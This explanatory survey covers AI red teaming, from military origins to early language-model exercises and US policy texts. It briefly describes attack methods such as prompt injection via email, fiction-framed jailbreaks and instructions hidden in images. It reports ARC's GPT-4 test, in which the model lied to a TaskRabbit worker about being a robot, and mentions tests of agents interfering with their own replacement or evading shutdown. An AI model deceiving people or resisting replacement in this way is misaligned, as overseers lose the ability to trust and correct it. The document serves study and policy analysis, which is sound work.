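# How corporate compliance demand is reshaping what counts as AI red teaming

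## What did red teaming mean before it was applied to AI?

Red teaming is the practice of testing a plan or system by acting as its adversary, to find weaknesses its owners missed. The US military gave the practice its name during the Cold War, and computer security specialists later took it up. AI red teaming applies the same idea to AI systems, such as the language models behind chatbots. Since 2023 it has spread into law, consultancy and corporate compliance. A company may now commission a test mainly because it must show a regulator, court, customer, insurer or auditor that it tested. This compliance demand may have shifted testers' attention from catastrophic risks to embarrassing or legally costly output. Whether it did depends partly on what testers looked for beforehand.

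### From war games to computer networks

Red stood for the enemy in war games before the term "red team" existed. In the early nineteenth century, Prussian officers trained on Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game in which blue pieces were their own forces and red pieces were the enemy (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, 2025). During the Cold War, red stood for the Soviet Union in simulations that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran for the US government. By the 1960s the US military was formally using "red team" for the people who modelled Soviet behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey of the field (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024).

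John Sandoz led a red team in 1999 and 2000, in an experiment on future ways of finding and destroying mobile missile launchers. His paper *Red Teaming* (Sandoz, 2001) described a red team as "not a scripted opponent but an adaptive adversary". Its members try to reason from the enemy's beliefs and culture, watch what the blue side does, and change their own plan in response. Sandoz gave the example of Kosovo, where Serb forces had set out decoys and used their air defences only intermittently. As a result, NATO could not destroy the defences, and its aircraft had to bomb from heights that reduced their accuracy. A script written in advance would probably not have included these tactics.

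The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on science, used a wider definition in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). It counted devil's advocates and independent advisory panels as red teams because they also exist to challenge the organisation that set them up. The board thought the military's record with red teams was "mixed at best". Its model case was a Navy programme that had looked since the early 1970s for ways an enemy might endanger American missile submarines. The board credited the programme's long life to steady funding, access to the details of the submarines, and a senior official outside the submarine programme who could act on the findings.

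Other cases went less well. Small groups of young engineers, working without classified information, had built countermeasures to American missile defences and demonstrated several in flight tests, but the board could not tell whether the missile defence programme had taken much notice. Planners had billed Millennium Challenge, a large exercise in 2002, as an experiment in which the opposing force would have some freedom to act. The board judged it more of a demonstration, with events too orchestrated to allow free play. The board also warned in 2003 that the bureaucracy could "capture" a red team, or that a team could capture itself by guessing what its sponsor wanted.

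In computer security, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, had red teams assessing classified systems in the 1980s, according to Majumdar and colleagues. Sandia National Laboratories, a government national security laboratory, founded its own team, known as IDART, in 1996. Ruth Duggan, the team's leader, reported in Sandia's *Keep telling yourself* that it had found specific weaknesses in every system it examined. IDART began an assessment by identifying "nightmare consequences" for the system's owner, then looked for vulnerabilities that could cause them.

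### Eligible Receiver 97

The best-known early exercise took place over four days in June 1997. An NSA red team played hostile forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba that wanted to pressure Washington into changing its policies, while a blue team from several agencies recommended responses. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) reconstructs the exercise from declassified documents. The scenario began with attacks on power grids and emergency phone lines in eight American cities, followed by attacks on military telephone, fax and computer networks. It also included physical actions, such as a mock hijacking at sea and hostage-taking at satellite tracking sites.

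Security Magazine's *Four Days in June* reports that the red team actually broke into the computers of US Pacific Command, but that the attack on the grid and the emergency lines was a tabletop game that supplied events for the rest of the exercise. Eligible Receiver is therefore strong evidence about the military's networks but much weaker evidence about the grid.

The military results were embarrassing. The attackers used off-the-shelf equipment and tools anyone could find on the internet. SC Magazine, summarising a book by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reported that they got into the National Military Command Center on the first day, and that many of the systems they entered had very simple passwords or required no login. Keith Abernethy, who ran the red team's targeting, later said the team had used only about 30% of what it could have.

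Some of the findings had little to do with passwords and would not have come from searching a server for security holes. Among the documents, Martelle found a Marine general's observation that it was hard to tell criminal activity from a directed attack, and therefore to decide whether the military or the police should respond.

Months after the Eligible Receiver exercise, real intruders broke into military computers in an incident known as Solar Sunrise. Briefing slides from the Joint Chiefs of Staff recorded that the incident had confirmed the exercise's findings that legal issues were unresolved and there was no effective warning system. By then the Pentagon was speeding up plans for a scale of alert levels for its networks. In December 1998 it set up its first joint command for defending them, the ancestor of today's US Cyber Command. The exercise's closing slides, in the Department of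 Defense's *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, proposed using red teams in later exercises and checking there whether the fixes worked.

### Red team, penetration test, audit

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its patient records are safe. A penetration tester takes a defined system, such as the records server, and tries to break in. An auditor checks whether the hospital meets a written standard, such as whether passwords expire and whether anyone reviews the access logs. A red team starts with the adversary, asking who would want to hurt the hospital and why. It may conclude that a blackmailer would call the help desk posing as a surgeon, or would quietly alter blood types instead of stealing anything. A red team also has a scope, a written statement of which system, harms and methods it may test, but it chooses how to attack within those limits.

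Sandia National Laboratories' customer fact sheet, *Assessment Choices*, gives similar advice. It recommends a penetration test to learn whether and how someone can breach security, an audit to learn whether systems and policies meet a standard, and a red team for a custom or critical system that faces capable or adaptive adversaries.

In practice, red teaming and penetration testing overlap. Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Teaming Quick Reference Sheet* (2017) lists penetration testing as one of eight types of red teaming. Sandia also complained to its customers that many providers' red teaming differed little from checklist-based penetration tests or audits. Sandia had its own service to promote, but the complaint suggests that vendors were stretching the label even in ordinary computer security work that didn't involve AI.

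Duggan and her Sandia colleague Brad Wood described their red teaming of five government research projects in *Red Teaming of Advanced Information Assurance Concepts* (1999). Feffer and colleagues report that the pair insisted red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who mistake it for one may share less about possible vulnerabilities. An engineer who knows where a system is weak has good reason to tell a red team, whose job is to help fix it, but may keep quiet with an auditor because the department could lose its certificate.

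A clean result from a red team also means something different from a clean audit. An auditor can certify that a company met a standard on a given day. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, but it cannot guarantee that there are none, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in its account of a workshop on AI testing (CSET, 2025). How reassuring a clean result is depends on the team's skills. *Red Team Methodology*, a Sandia explainer, gives the example of a team that can imitate two of an organisation's possible adversaries but lacks the skills to imitate a third. The organisation learns very little from that team's clean result if the third adversary is the one that matters.

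Red teaming already had some connection to compliance before it was applied to AI. Majumdar and colleagues note that Special Publication 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, includes controls for red team exercises. An auditor working from such a list could treat an exercise as one item to check, recording that it took place without asking whether the adversary was plausible.

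### The 2018 proposal for AI

Brundage, Avin and colleagues proposed red teaming for AI in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report that grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford. They wanted AI developers to use it extensively to find and fix security vulnerabilities and "safety issues", especially in critical systems. They put red teaming first on their list of cybersecurity practices for AI researchers to study and adopt.

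The threats they had in mind came from people who meant harm. Some were digital, such as automated phishing or the poisoning of a model's training data. Others were physical, such as swarms of small drones, or political, such as faked videos and propaganda tailored to its targets. Red teaming looked especially suitable for AI-assisted hacking and for adversarial machine learning, which studies inputs crafted to fool a model. One such input is a photograph altered so slightly that a person sees no change but the software misidentifies what is in it.

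The 2018 report did not cover unintended harm. It noted that algorithmic bias had so far received more attention than deliberate attacks, and it left the problem of building systems that reliably pursue their designers' goals to the related literature on AI safety. Both subjects later became part of AI red teaming. The report is therefore a poor standard for judging whether later practice strayed from its original purpose, although it did say that red teaming AI more broadly "seems generally beneficial". It also asked who should be responsible for such exercises and what would give anyone an incentive to run them. Laws and contracts that require testing are one possible answer.

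### Four families of risk

A developer trains a model. A deployer builds it into a product or uses it in its business, like a bank whose customer chatbot runs on another company's model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user or owner. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. Misalignment means that an AI system itself pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by deceiving them.

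The risks that AI red teams may test for fall into four families.

| Family | What goes wrong | An example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Application security risk | An attacker makes a deployed AI product leak data or take actions it should not | The tester hides an instruction in an email and watches whether an office assistant that reads the inbox sends the contact list to an outside address |
| Reputational and legal risk | The system's output embarrasses its owner or exposes it to liability, for example through bias, offensive text or wrong advice | The tester keeps asking a travel company's chatbot for a refund that its terms rule out, to see whether it eventually promises one |
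| Catastrophic misuse risk | People use an AI system to cause mass harm, for example with biological weapons or large cyberattacks | A biologist poses as a novice and tries, through a series of harmless-looking questions, to get help with producing a dangerous pathogen |
| Misalignment risk | The system itself pursues aims its developers did not intend | The tester lets an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, discover that its operators plan to replace it, then watches whether it interferes and whether it admits to having done so |

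The old definition of red teaming fits some of these families better than others. Application security and catastrophic misuse both assume a hostile person whom the tester can imitate. Reputational harm doesn't require an adversary, since a customer asking an ordinary question can cause it. In a misalignment test, the suspected adversary is the system itself, so the tester sets up a situation and observes what the system does. Participants in the CSET workshop generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods, but some red teamers and researchers say it doesn't have to, because the term now covers safety testing in which nobody plays an attacker.

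A single result can also belong to two families. A tester might, for example, jailbreak a supermarket's recipe chatbot and get it to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. For the supermarket, the problem is mainly reputational, and a screenshot would be enough to cause it even if the instructions were nonsense. Someone testing for catastrophic misuse would want to know whether the instructions were correct and whether they gave an attacker anything that a library could not. CSET drew a similar contrast between developers of commercial products, who may care most about product safety, and organisations concerned with national security, which look for harm on the scale of a society. The supermarket could solve its problem with a filter that keeps the chatbot on the subject of food, but the developer's underlying model, which other deployers also use, would still give the same answer.

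## What were the first red teams for language models looking for?

The best-documented early red-teaming exercises on language models took place in 2022 and 2023, before any law required a company to run one. The models are long out of date, and so are the findings about their abilities, but what the testers chose to look for provides a baseline for judging whether compliance has changed AI red teaming.

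### Automated attacks at DeepMind, 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes using one language model to find faults in another. Its motivating example was Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft launched in 2016 and took down within 16 hours, after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft later said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but made "a critical oversight" about this one. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, wanted to catch such oversights before release.

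Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Gopher also served as the attacker, writing questions for the chatbot to answer. A classifier, a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text, flagged the bad answers. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the attacking model the start of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It wrote half a million questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew an offensive reply.

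That percentage is an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the unwanted behaviour, and it can mislead. Perez and colleagues pushed it above 40% by rewarding the attacking model for drawing offensive replies from the chatbot, but 78% of the questions it then wrote contained the word "invisible". These were variations on one question that worked, roughly what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This version's success rate was more than ten times that of the simple one, although its questions were far less varied.

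Perez and colleagues then looked for other harms. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When they steered the questions towards phone numbers, 3,206 of 100,000 replies contained one, and in one case the chatbot gave a hospital's number as its own. They also compared how the chatbot talked about different groups of people. It was often offensive about white men and favourable about Sufi Muslims, which they blamed on the wording of its standing instructions. In longer conversations, one offensive reply made the next more likely.

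Most of this belongs to the reputational and legal family, and the leaked data overlaps with application security. Perez and colleagues did not test for catastrophic misuse, and they raised misalignment only as a future use of the method. In DeepMind's post about the work, they suggested that it might find harms from "inner misalignment", which roughly means that a model has learned a different goal from the one its developers trained it towards.

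The method favoured tests for offensive text. An automated test needs an automated way to assess replies, and DeepMind could train a classifier for offensive ones because other researchers had published about 5,000 conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke chatbots. A simple pattern search was enough to find phone numbers. Judging whether a reply would help someone make a pathogen would have taken a specialist. Perez and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, warning that a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation.

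### Crowdworkers at Anthropic, 2022

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI developer Anthropic recruited 324 US crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to attack language models. Most came through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

The researchers told workers to make an AI assistant behave badly and "to get it to say obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things". They deliberately left "harmful" undefined. Workers saw some example topics but could pick their own. At each turn, the assistant offered two replies and the worker chose the more harmful one. After the conversation, the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

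Anthropic published the resulting data set of 38,961 attacks. Reviewers tagged a sample of 1,000 with up to two topics each, and these five came up most often:

- discrimination and injustice
- hate speech and offensive language
- violence and incitement
- unethical behaviour without violence, such as lying and cheating
- bullying and harassment

Terrorism, child abuse and self-harm were among the less common tags. In a policy memo by Anthropic, a map of the attacks shows a similar spread, with clusters for offensive jokes, racist language, theft, piracy, misinformation, and making and smuggling drugs. Ganguli and colleagues also found 916 attempts to get personal information out of the assistant.

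These counts partly reflect how the workers were paid. They were paid per set of conversations, so they earned more by working faster. Some wrote a template asking for an insulting term for a certain group, starting with a certain letter, and then changed only the group and the letter. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of all the attacks. Feffer and colleagues, whose survey covers this exercise, observed that crowds with little time tend to choose easy attacks, so more complex risks may remain completely untested.

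Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged gaps in their red teaming. They saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models had learned from computer code. Some workers asked how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, but without expertise in weapons or chemistry, the researchers could not judge how harmful the answers were. Reviewers often disagreed even about ordinary bad behaviour. Their agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

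Anthropic used this offensive text to make its assistant less harmful. Its researchers trained a second model on the workers' choices between replies to score how harmless a reply was, then used those scores to train the assistant. Larger assistants trained this way were harder to attack, while the other types the researchers tested showed no such improvement with size. A company that wants to offer a well-behaved general assistant has good reason to collect such data even if no regulator asks for it.

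Some early testers also looked for legal risks. Ganguli and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier expert red team for DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator. That team's categories of harm included copyright and trademarks.

### Weapons and self-replication, 2022 and 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), more than 50 took part, from fields including fairness, disinformation, law, education, healthcare, chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk, cybersecurity and alignment research. OpenAI's list of risks included false statements, biased content, weapons, economic disruption and "risky emergent behaviors", such as a model seeking power.

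The testers asked whether GPT-4 would help someone develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They researched the same questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines and compared how long each took. GPT-4 saved time, in some cases several hours, without a loss of accuracy. It could also suggest equipment and companies, including some more likely to violate US export restrictions. But its answers were often too vague to use, and long ones tended to contain errors. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to make such weapons, since an attacker would still need materials and laboratory equipment.

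The comparison with a search engine makes this a test for catastrophic misuse, unlike the crowdworkers' questions about bombs.

One part of the work came close to testing for misalignment. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code and delegate tasks to copies of itself, and concluded that it was ineffective at all three. In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to block automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model, which ARC had prompted to reason out loud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

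The episode is an early example of a model deceiving a person during a safety test. It is weaker evidence that the model had aims of its own, because ARC had set the task and was testing what the model could do. ARC also had no access to the final version of the model and could not train it further for the task.

OpenAI built automated measurements for hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, and used them to compare successive versions of the model during training. Its tests on weapons and self-replication relied more on the judgement of experts, who are harder to bring back for every new version. Offensive and illicit content was therefore easier to check routinely.

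OpenAI also acknowledged that its choice of experts probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". It was already using the term "red teaming" loosely, before compliance demand could have broadened its meaning. In a footnote to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the company explained that it used the term for all this work for simplicity, although much of it was stress testing or a search for edge cases, and that it was looking for clearer terms to avoid "false assurances".

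*Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, which Anthropic published in July 2023, describes a much narrower project than the company's work with crowdworkers. Over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing whether its model could provide harmful biological information, such as how to design and acquire weapons. The experts first defined which information was dangerous, how someone might combine it to do harm, and how accurate it had to be. A single alarming answer counted for little, because causing harm often requires many correct pieces of information. The experts worked with a secure version of the model that lacked the public version's monitoring, and they learned to jailbreak the model.

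They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though infrequently in most of the areas they studied. Anthropic thought the effect on a bad actor's abilities was probably small at the time but might become a real risk within two to three years. It also reported that changing the training and filtering the model's output reduced the danger. It kept the details secret, so outsiders could not check how strong the evidence was. The company planned to expand the work, and according to its *Strategic warning for AI risk*, it was later running controlled studies comparing novices with and without access to a model.

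Anthropic published its account five days after the White House announced voluntary commitments by AI companies to test for risks such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Anthropic had joined the commitments and said it had advocated for them, but the experts' work had begun months earlier. It is therefore hard to tell which influenced the other, since Anthropic was already worried about biological weapons when it helped bring about a public promise to test for them. On misalignment, Anthropic named deception as a longer-term risk to which the same approach might later apply.

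### Microsoft's team moves beyond security

Microsoft's AI red team began in computer security, years before ChatGPT. The company dates it to 2018, while CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) reports that Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who leads it, launched it in 2019. At first the team attacked machine learning systems much as a security team would attack any other software, testing whether an intruder could steal data, corrupt it or disable the system. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states and other advanced attackers.

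The attacks that the team had built for older systems did not work on GPT-4, and it had to rebuild its tools and reconsider what it was testing for. The attackers it imagined now included what Siva Kumar called "a teenager with a potty mouth", someone with no technical training but plenty of time and ideas. By August 2023 Microsoft was using "AI red teaming" as an umbrella term for both security and "responsible AI", as SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Guidance and Resources for AI Red Teams* reported. Responsible AI is the company's heading for harms such as bias, offensive content and bad advice.

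The new remit was wider, and Siva Kumar's team came to include a psychologist and a linguist, who can help assess harm to ordinary users, as well as a bioweapons specialist.

The wording of a prompt alone is also weak evidence of what the tester was concerned about. Siva Kumar wrote in SC Media that AI red teamers joke that everyone now knows the recipe for meth and how to hot-wire a car, because early jailbreaks used such requests as a proof of concept. The tester may not have cared about meth, and may have used the recipe only as a convenient sign that the model's refusals had failed.

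*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security, but responsible-AI harms took up a growing share of its operations afterwards. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave two reasons for the expansion, neither of them a legal duty: AI systems had become more capable, and Microsoft was building more new AI products.

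Their five case studies show the range:

- Testers put harmful instructions into an image to get past a model's refusals.
- They examined whether a language model could run a scam by voice.
- They checked how a chatbot responded to a user in distress.
- They asked an image generator for pictures of bosses and secretaries to see which gender it gave them.
- They found that an outdated component in a video-processing product could let an attacker reach internal systems.

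Only the last of these is an ordinary software vulnerability. The distressed user and the picture of a secretary involve no adversary. Bullwinkel and colleagues allowed for such cases, writing that a tester may imitate a typical customer as well as a scammer.

The report lists eight lessons. Testers should begin with what a system can do and what damage could follow, much as Sandia's IDART team had begun with "nightmare consequences" decades earlier. Simple tricks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated attacks. Red teaming differs from running a fixed set of benchmark questions, because a benchmark cannot reveal a kind of harm nobody has thought of yet. Automation helps testers cover more ground, but human judgement remains crucial. Responsible-AI harms are pervasive and hard to measure. Language models make existing security risks worse and add new ones, and securing them is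 never complete.

The need for human judgement affects which risks get tested. Bullwinkel and colleagues noted that language models were reasonably good at recognising hate speech in another model's replies, but less reliable on specialised subjects such as medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction. A team that wants to test 100 products can therefore automate the search for offensive text much more easily than the search for catastrophic misuse. The researchers still considered it an open question how to test for dangerous capabilities such as deception.

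Microsoft's red team shifted its focus from application security towards reputational harm. It had no earlier programme on catastrophic risk.

### Six exercises and 104 papers

Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises found through public reports and news stories. These were DeepMind's tests of Gopher, Anthropic's tests of an early Claude, OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, Anthropic's national security testing of Claude 2, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, were more common than specific ones.

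Every exercise found problems, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. This gives some support to the suspicion that a red team's findings could not stop a launch, and it helped Feffer and colleagues argue that claims about red teaming can verge on "security theater". There are also innocent explanations. Developers proposed or made changes in response to the findings, though outsiders often could not tell whether these were adequate. Ganguli and colleagues were developing a method and collecting training data, so their exercise hardly tested whether bad results can block a release. A search of public reports would also miss any company that shelved a model after a bad result and never disclosed it.

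Feffer and colleagues also sorted 104 research papers on red teaming and jailbreaking by the kind of risk each studied. They called a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about how to define it or how threatening it is. They called it "consentive" if people agree on both, so that a properly working system should not produce such output in any context.

| Category | Papers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
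| Dissentive | 69 | Hate speech, sexual or violent images, how to build a bomb, a plan to destroy humanity |
| Consentive | 19 | Private information, leaked training data, insecure code, material for phishing |
| Both | 14 | Hate speech together with leaked personal information |
| Neither | 2 | Work that begins without a fixed definition of harm |

Two thirds of the papers dealt only with dissentive risks. The categories sort risks by whether people agree on what a model may say, not by severity, so this share doesn't show that researchers preferred embarrassing output to serious danger. A plan to destroy humanity counts as dissentive even though it is more serious than one person's leaked phone number, which is consentive. Bomb-making counts as dissentive partly because related information is available on Wikipedia and in popular fiction, so people disagree about whether a chatbot does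 any harm by repeating it. The 19 consentive papers are mostly about privacy and security, so their number doesn't measure how much work was done on catastrophic risk.

Sorting the papers again by the severity of their prompts wouldn't solve the problem. The researchers who asked for a plan to destroy humanity were testing whether a string of odd characters at the end of a request would make a model comply, so their result didn't depend on whether the plan would work.

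The 104 papers are also research publications, found partly by searching for the word "jailbreak", so they are a poor guide to how companies divided their testing budgets. The Perez and Ganguli papers, for example, each count once in the "both" category, however many thousands of attacks they involved.

Offensive output was already a prominent target in 2022, when no company had a legal duty to test for it, because developers remembered Tay and wanted well-behaved assistants, and because software could recognise insults. Expert testing for catastrophic misuse was under way by August 2022, also without a legal duty, but it was slow and relied on a few specialists. Apart from ARC's work on GPT-4, testing for misalignment mostly came later. If a corporate red team now spends its time on offensive text, that alone is not evidence that compliance changed the practice. Evidence of a shift would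 have to show that expert work became a smaller part of red teaming after 2023, or that companies came to accept the cheaper tests in its place.

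## How did red teaming enter policy, and which harms do the texts name?

Red teaming entered AI policy in the summer of 2023, when seven companies promised the White House they would do it and thousands of people tried it at a hacker conference. Over the next two years, a presidential order, a federal guide to AI risks and a European law covered it, sometimes as "adversarial testing". The harms these texts name depend largely on which companies they address. Texts for developers of the most powerful models focus on weapons, cyberattacks and sometimes models that escape human control. Guidance for companies in general has much more on bias, privacy and product security.

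### Seven companies make a promise

The seven were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023), by the privacy group EPIC. Their first commitment, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to have both insiders and outsiders red-team their new models. They promised "significant attention" to five subjects:

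- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the effects of giving a model tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's ability to copy itself
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination

Only the last of these is mainly about what a model says to its users. The list resembles the risks tested earlier in OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which included weapons, cybersecurity, bias and self-replication. The White House largely got companies to promise more of what some of them already did, so the commitments are poor evidence that policy changed what testers looked for. The commitments also give partly commercial reasons for red teaming, describing it as essential for "building successful products" and for public confidence, as well as for guarding against national security threats.

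The promise covered only major public releases of generative models more powerful than any then available. This excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2, which people were already using, and any new model weaker than GPT-4. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), a September version, instead compared each new model with the company's own best one, so a model weaker than GPT-4 could be covered. Companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

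The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (PBS, 2023) noted that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The commitments also set no minimum number of testers or test length, and named no result that would stop a release. The companies did promise to publish the results of adversarial testing for each major new model within the commitments' scope.

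Promising external red teaming was hardly controversial. Feffer and colleagues cite a survey in which 98% of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed that laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence should commission external red teaming before deploying powerful models.

### The DEF CON competition

In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a public red-teaming competition at DEF CON. Thousands of attendees signed up to attack eight language models from various companies, according to a later CSET analysis. The challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem and making it reveal a fake credit card number.

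A confident error is a reputational risk, and a leaked card number is a security or privacy failure. Neither challenge has much to do with the weapons at the top of the July list. A public competition would be a bad place to test for those, because its organisers would have to invite strangers to extract dangerous information.

Participants also had limited time and could use the models only through an interface, without access to their inner workings. Feffer and colleagues found that, as in Anthropic's exercise, participants typically went for easy attacks.

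CSET was more concerned that the competition would lead people to think red teaming consists mainly of typing prompts into a chatbot. Attackers can also harm an AI company by stealing its model or poisoning the data the model learns from. Many AI systems don't accept written prompts, so a definition based on prompting leaves them out. Some of the competition's organisers acknowledged that their use of the term was ambiguous.

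The companies' internal work was broader than the public competition. CSET noted that Google's account of its red teaming included attempts to copy a model and to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. NVIDIA's account included tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a failure. CSET still thought the competition was a good way to teach the public why AI needs testing.

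### A broad definition and a narrow duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. The order uses red teaming in two quite different ways.

It defines AI red-teaming broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Dedicated teams using adversarial methods do this work "most often", so testing without an adversary can also count. Its examples of flaws are "harmful or discriminatory outputs", undesirable behaviour, limitations and the risks of misuse. Under this definition, a Microsoft tester who asks an image generator for pictures of bosses is red teaming, and so is a biologist who tries to get a model's help with a pathogen.

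The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *AI Hacking in the White House's Executive Order* observed that the order's definition of red teaming seemed broader than the usual meaning in security, and suggested that legal protections might need to evolve with it.

The order's reporting duty was much narrower. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Until a more precise technical definition was set, the duty applied to any model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A bank that used another company's model for its customer chatbot did not have to report anything under this duty.

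The order also told NIST, the standards institute, to write guidelines for red-team tests. Until those existed, a developer's report had to include the results of any red teaming it had done on four subjects:

- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- its use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
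- whether it could replicate itself or spread

This list omits bias and offensive output, which are prominent in the definition. The government's own testing plans had a similar focus. The Department of Energy was to build tools to check whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats, or threats to critical infrastructure.

The order covered misalignment less fully. It listed evading human control through deception or obfuscation as one example of a dangerous ability, so a model that could do this could count as dual-use. But deception was not among the four subjects for red-team results. Self-replication was, though it does not necessarily involve misalignment, since a model might copy itself simply because someone told it to.

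The interim duty covered the results of "any" red teaming a company had conducted, so a company that had done none could apparently comply without doing any.

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about the order's effect in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*. They describe red teaming as "mandated" by the order and say the order gave it momentum. They say companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft followed by hiring professionals, consulting specialists, and paying outsourcing firms and gig workers. But OpenAI had begun recruiting GPT-4's testers 14 months before the order, Microsoft's team was already several years old, and the DEF CON competition had taken place that August. The order may well have led other companies to start red teaming, or OpenAI and Microsoft to do more of it. However, Zhang and colleagues were writing about how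 to automate the work and did not measure hiring before and after the order.

### NIST's guide for everyone else

The order gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to its general AI risk guide, covering generative AI. NIST published the Generative AI Profile, also known as AI 600-1, in July 2024 as part of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The profile is voluntary and meant for organisations in any sector, including those that only use AI.

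The profile lists 12 risks. One is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another, information security, combines two of this survey's families because it covers both the use of AI for hacking and attacks on AI systems. Most of the others would be familiar to a company's lawyers or press office, such as false statements, hateful content, privacy leaks, bias, copyright infringement and obscene images. NIST also included environmental impacts and people's emotional entanglement with chatbots, which are harder to categorize.

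None of the 12 risks in NIST's profile is about a system that pursues aims of its own. NIST limited the profile to risks already supported by evidence and left out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. That was a reasonable rule for a practical guide in 2024, and NIST allowed for later additions. But a company working through the list still has no reason to test whether its AI deceives the people in charge of it.

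NIST's evidence on weapons is from the same period, and the models studied are now long out of date. NIST cited research in which language models gave would-be attackers minimal help beyond what a search engine provides, but it kept the risk on its list and recommended continued assessment.

The profile then suggests just over 200 actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. Three of the actions for measuring risk spell out what a red team should look for:

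| Subject | What the red team tests |
|---|---|
| Security | Whether attackers can use prompt injection, poison the training data or copy the model, and whether the system will write malicious code or phishing messages |
| Privacy and intellectual property | Whether the system reveals training data, personal or confidential information, people's locations, or copyrighted and trademarked material |
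| Bias | How the system responds when a prompt changes only a detail such as a person's group, or gives almost no context, as with the single word "leader" |

Weapons appear in the tags for broader actions, such as deciding where red teaming is most useful and choosing people with the right expertise. The profile also recommends checking how a system handles requests that could help someone create weapons, but doesn't call that check red teaming. A compliance officer could turn the security, privacy and bias entries into a test plan fairly directly, but would have to find an expert and design the weapons tests from scratch.

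The profile's definition moves further from the military one. It closely follows the executive order but adds "inaccurate" outputs to the flaws that red teaming may find, so an ordinary factual mistake now counts as a flaw. The profile puts red teaming under "structured public feedback", alongside focus groups, surveys and field tests. NIST describes four kinds of red team: members of the public, experts, a mix of both, and people working with AI. The public version relies on large groups of ordinary users, who bring their own experience and may find problems that specialists miss, but they are not imitating an enemy.

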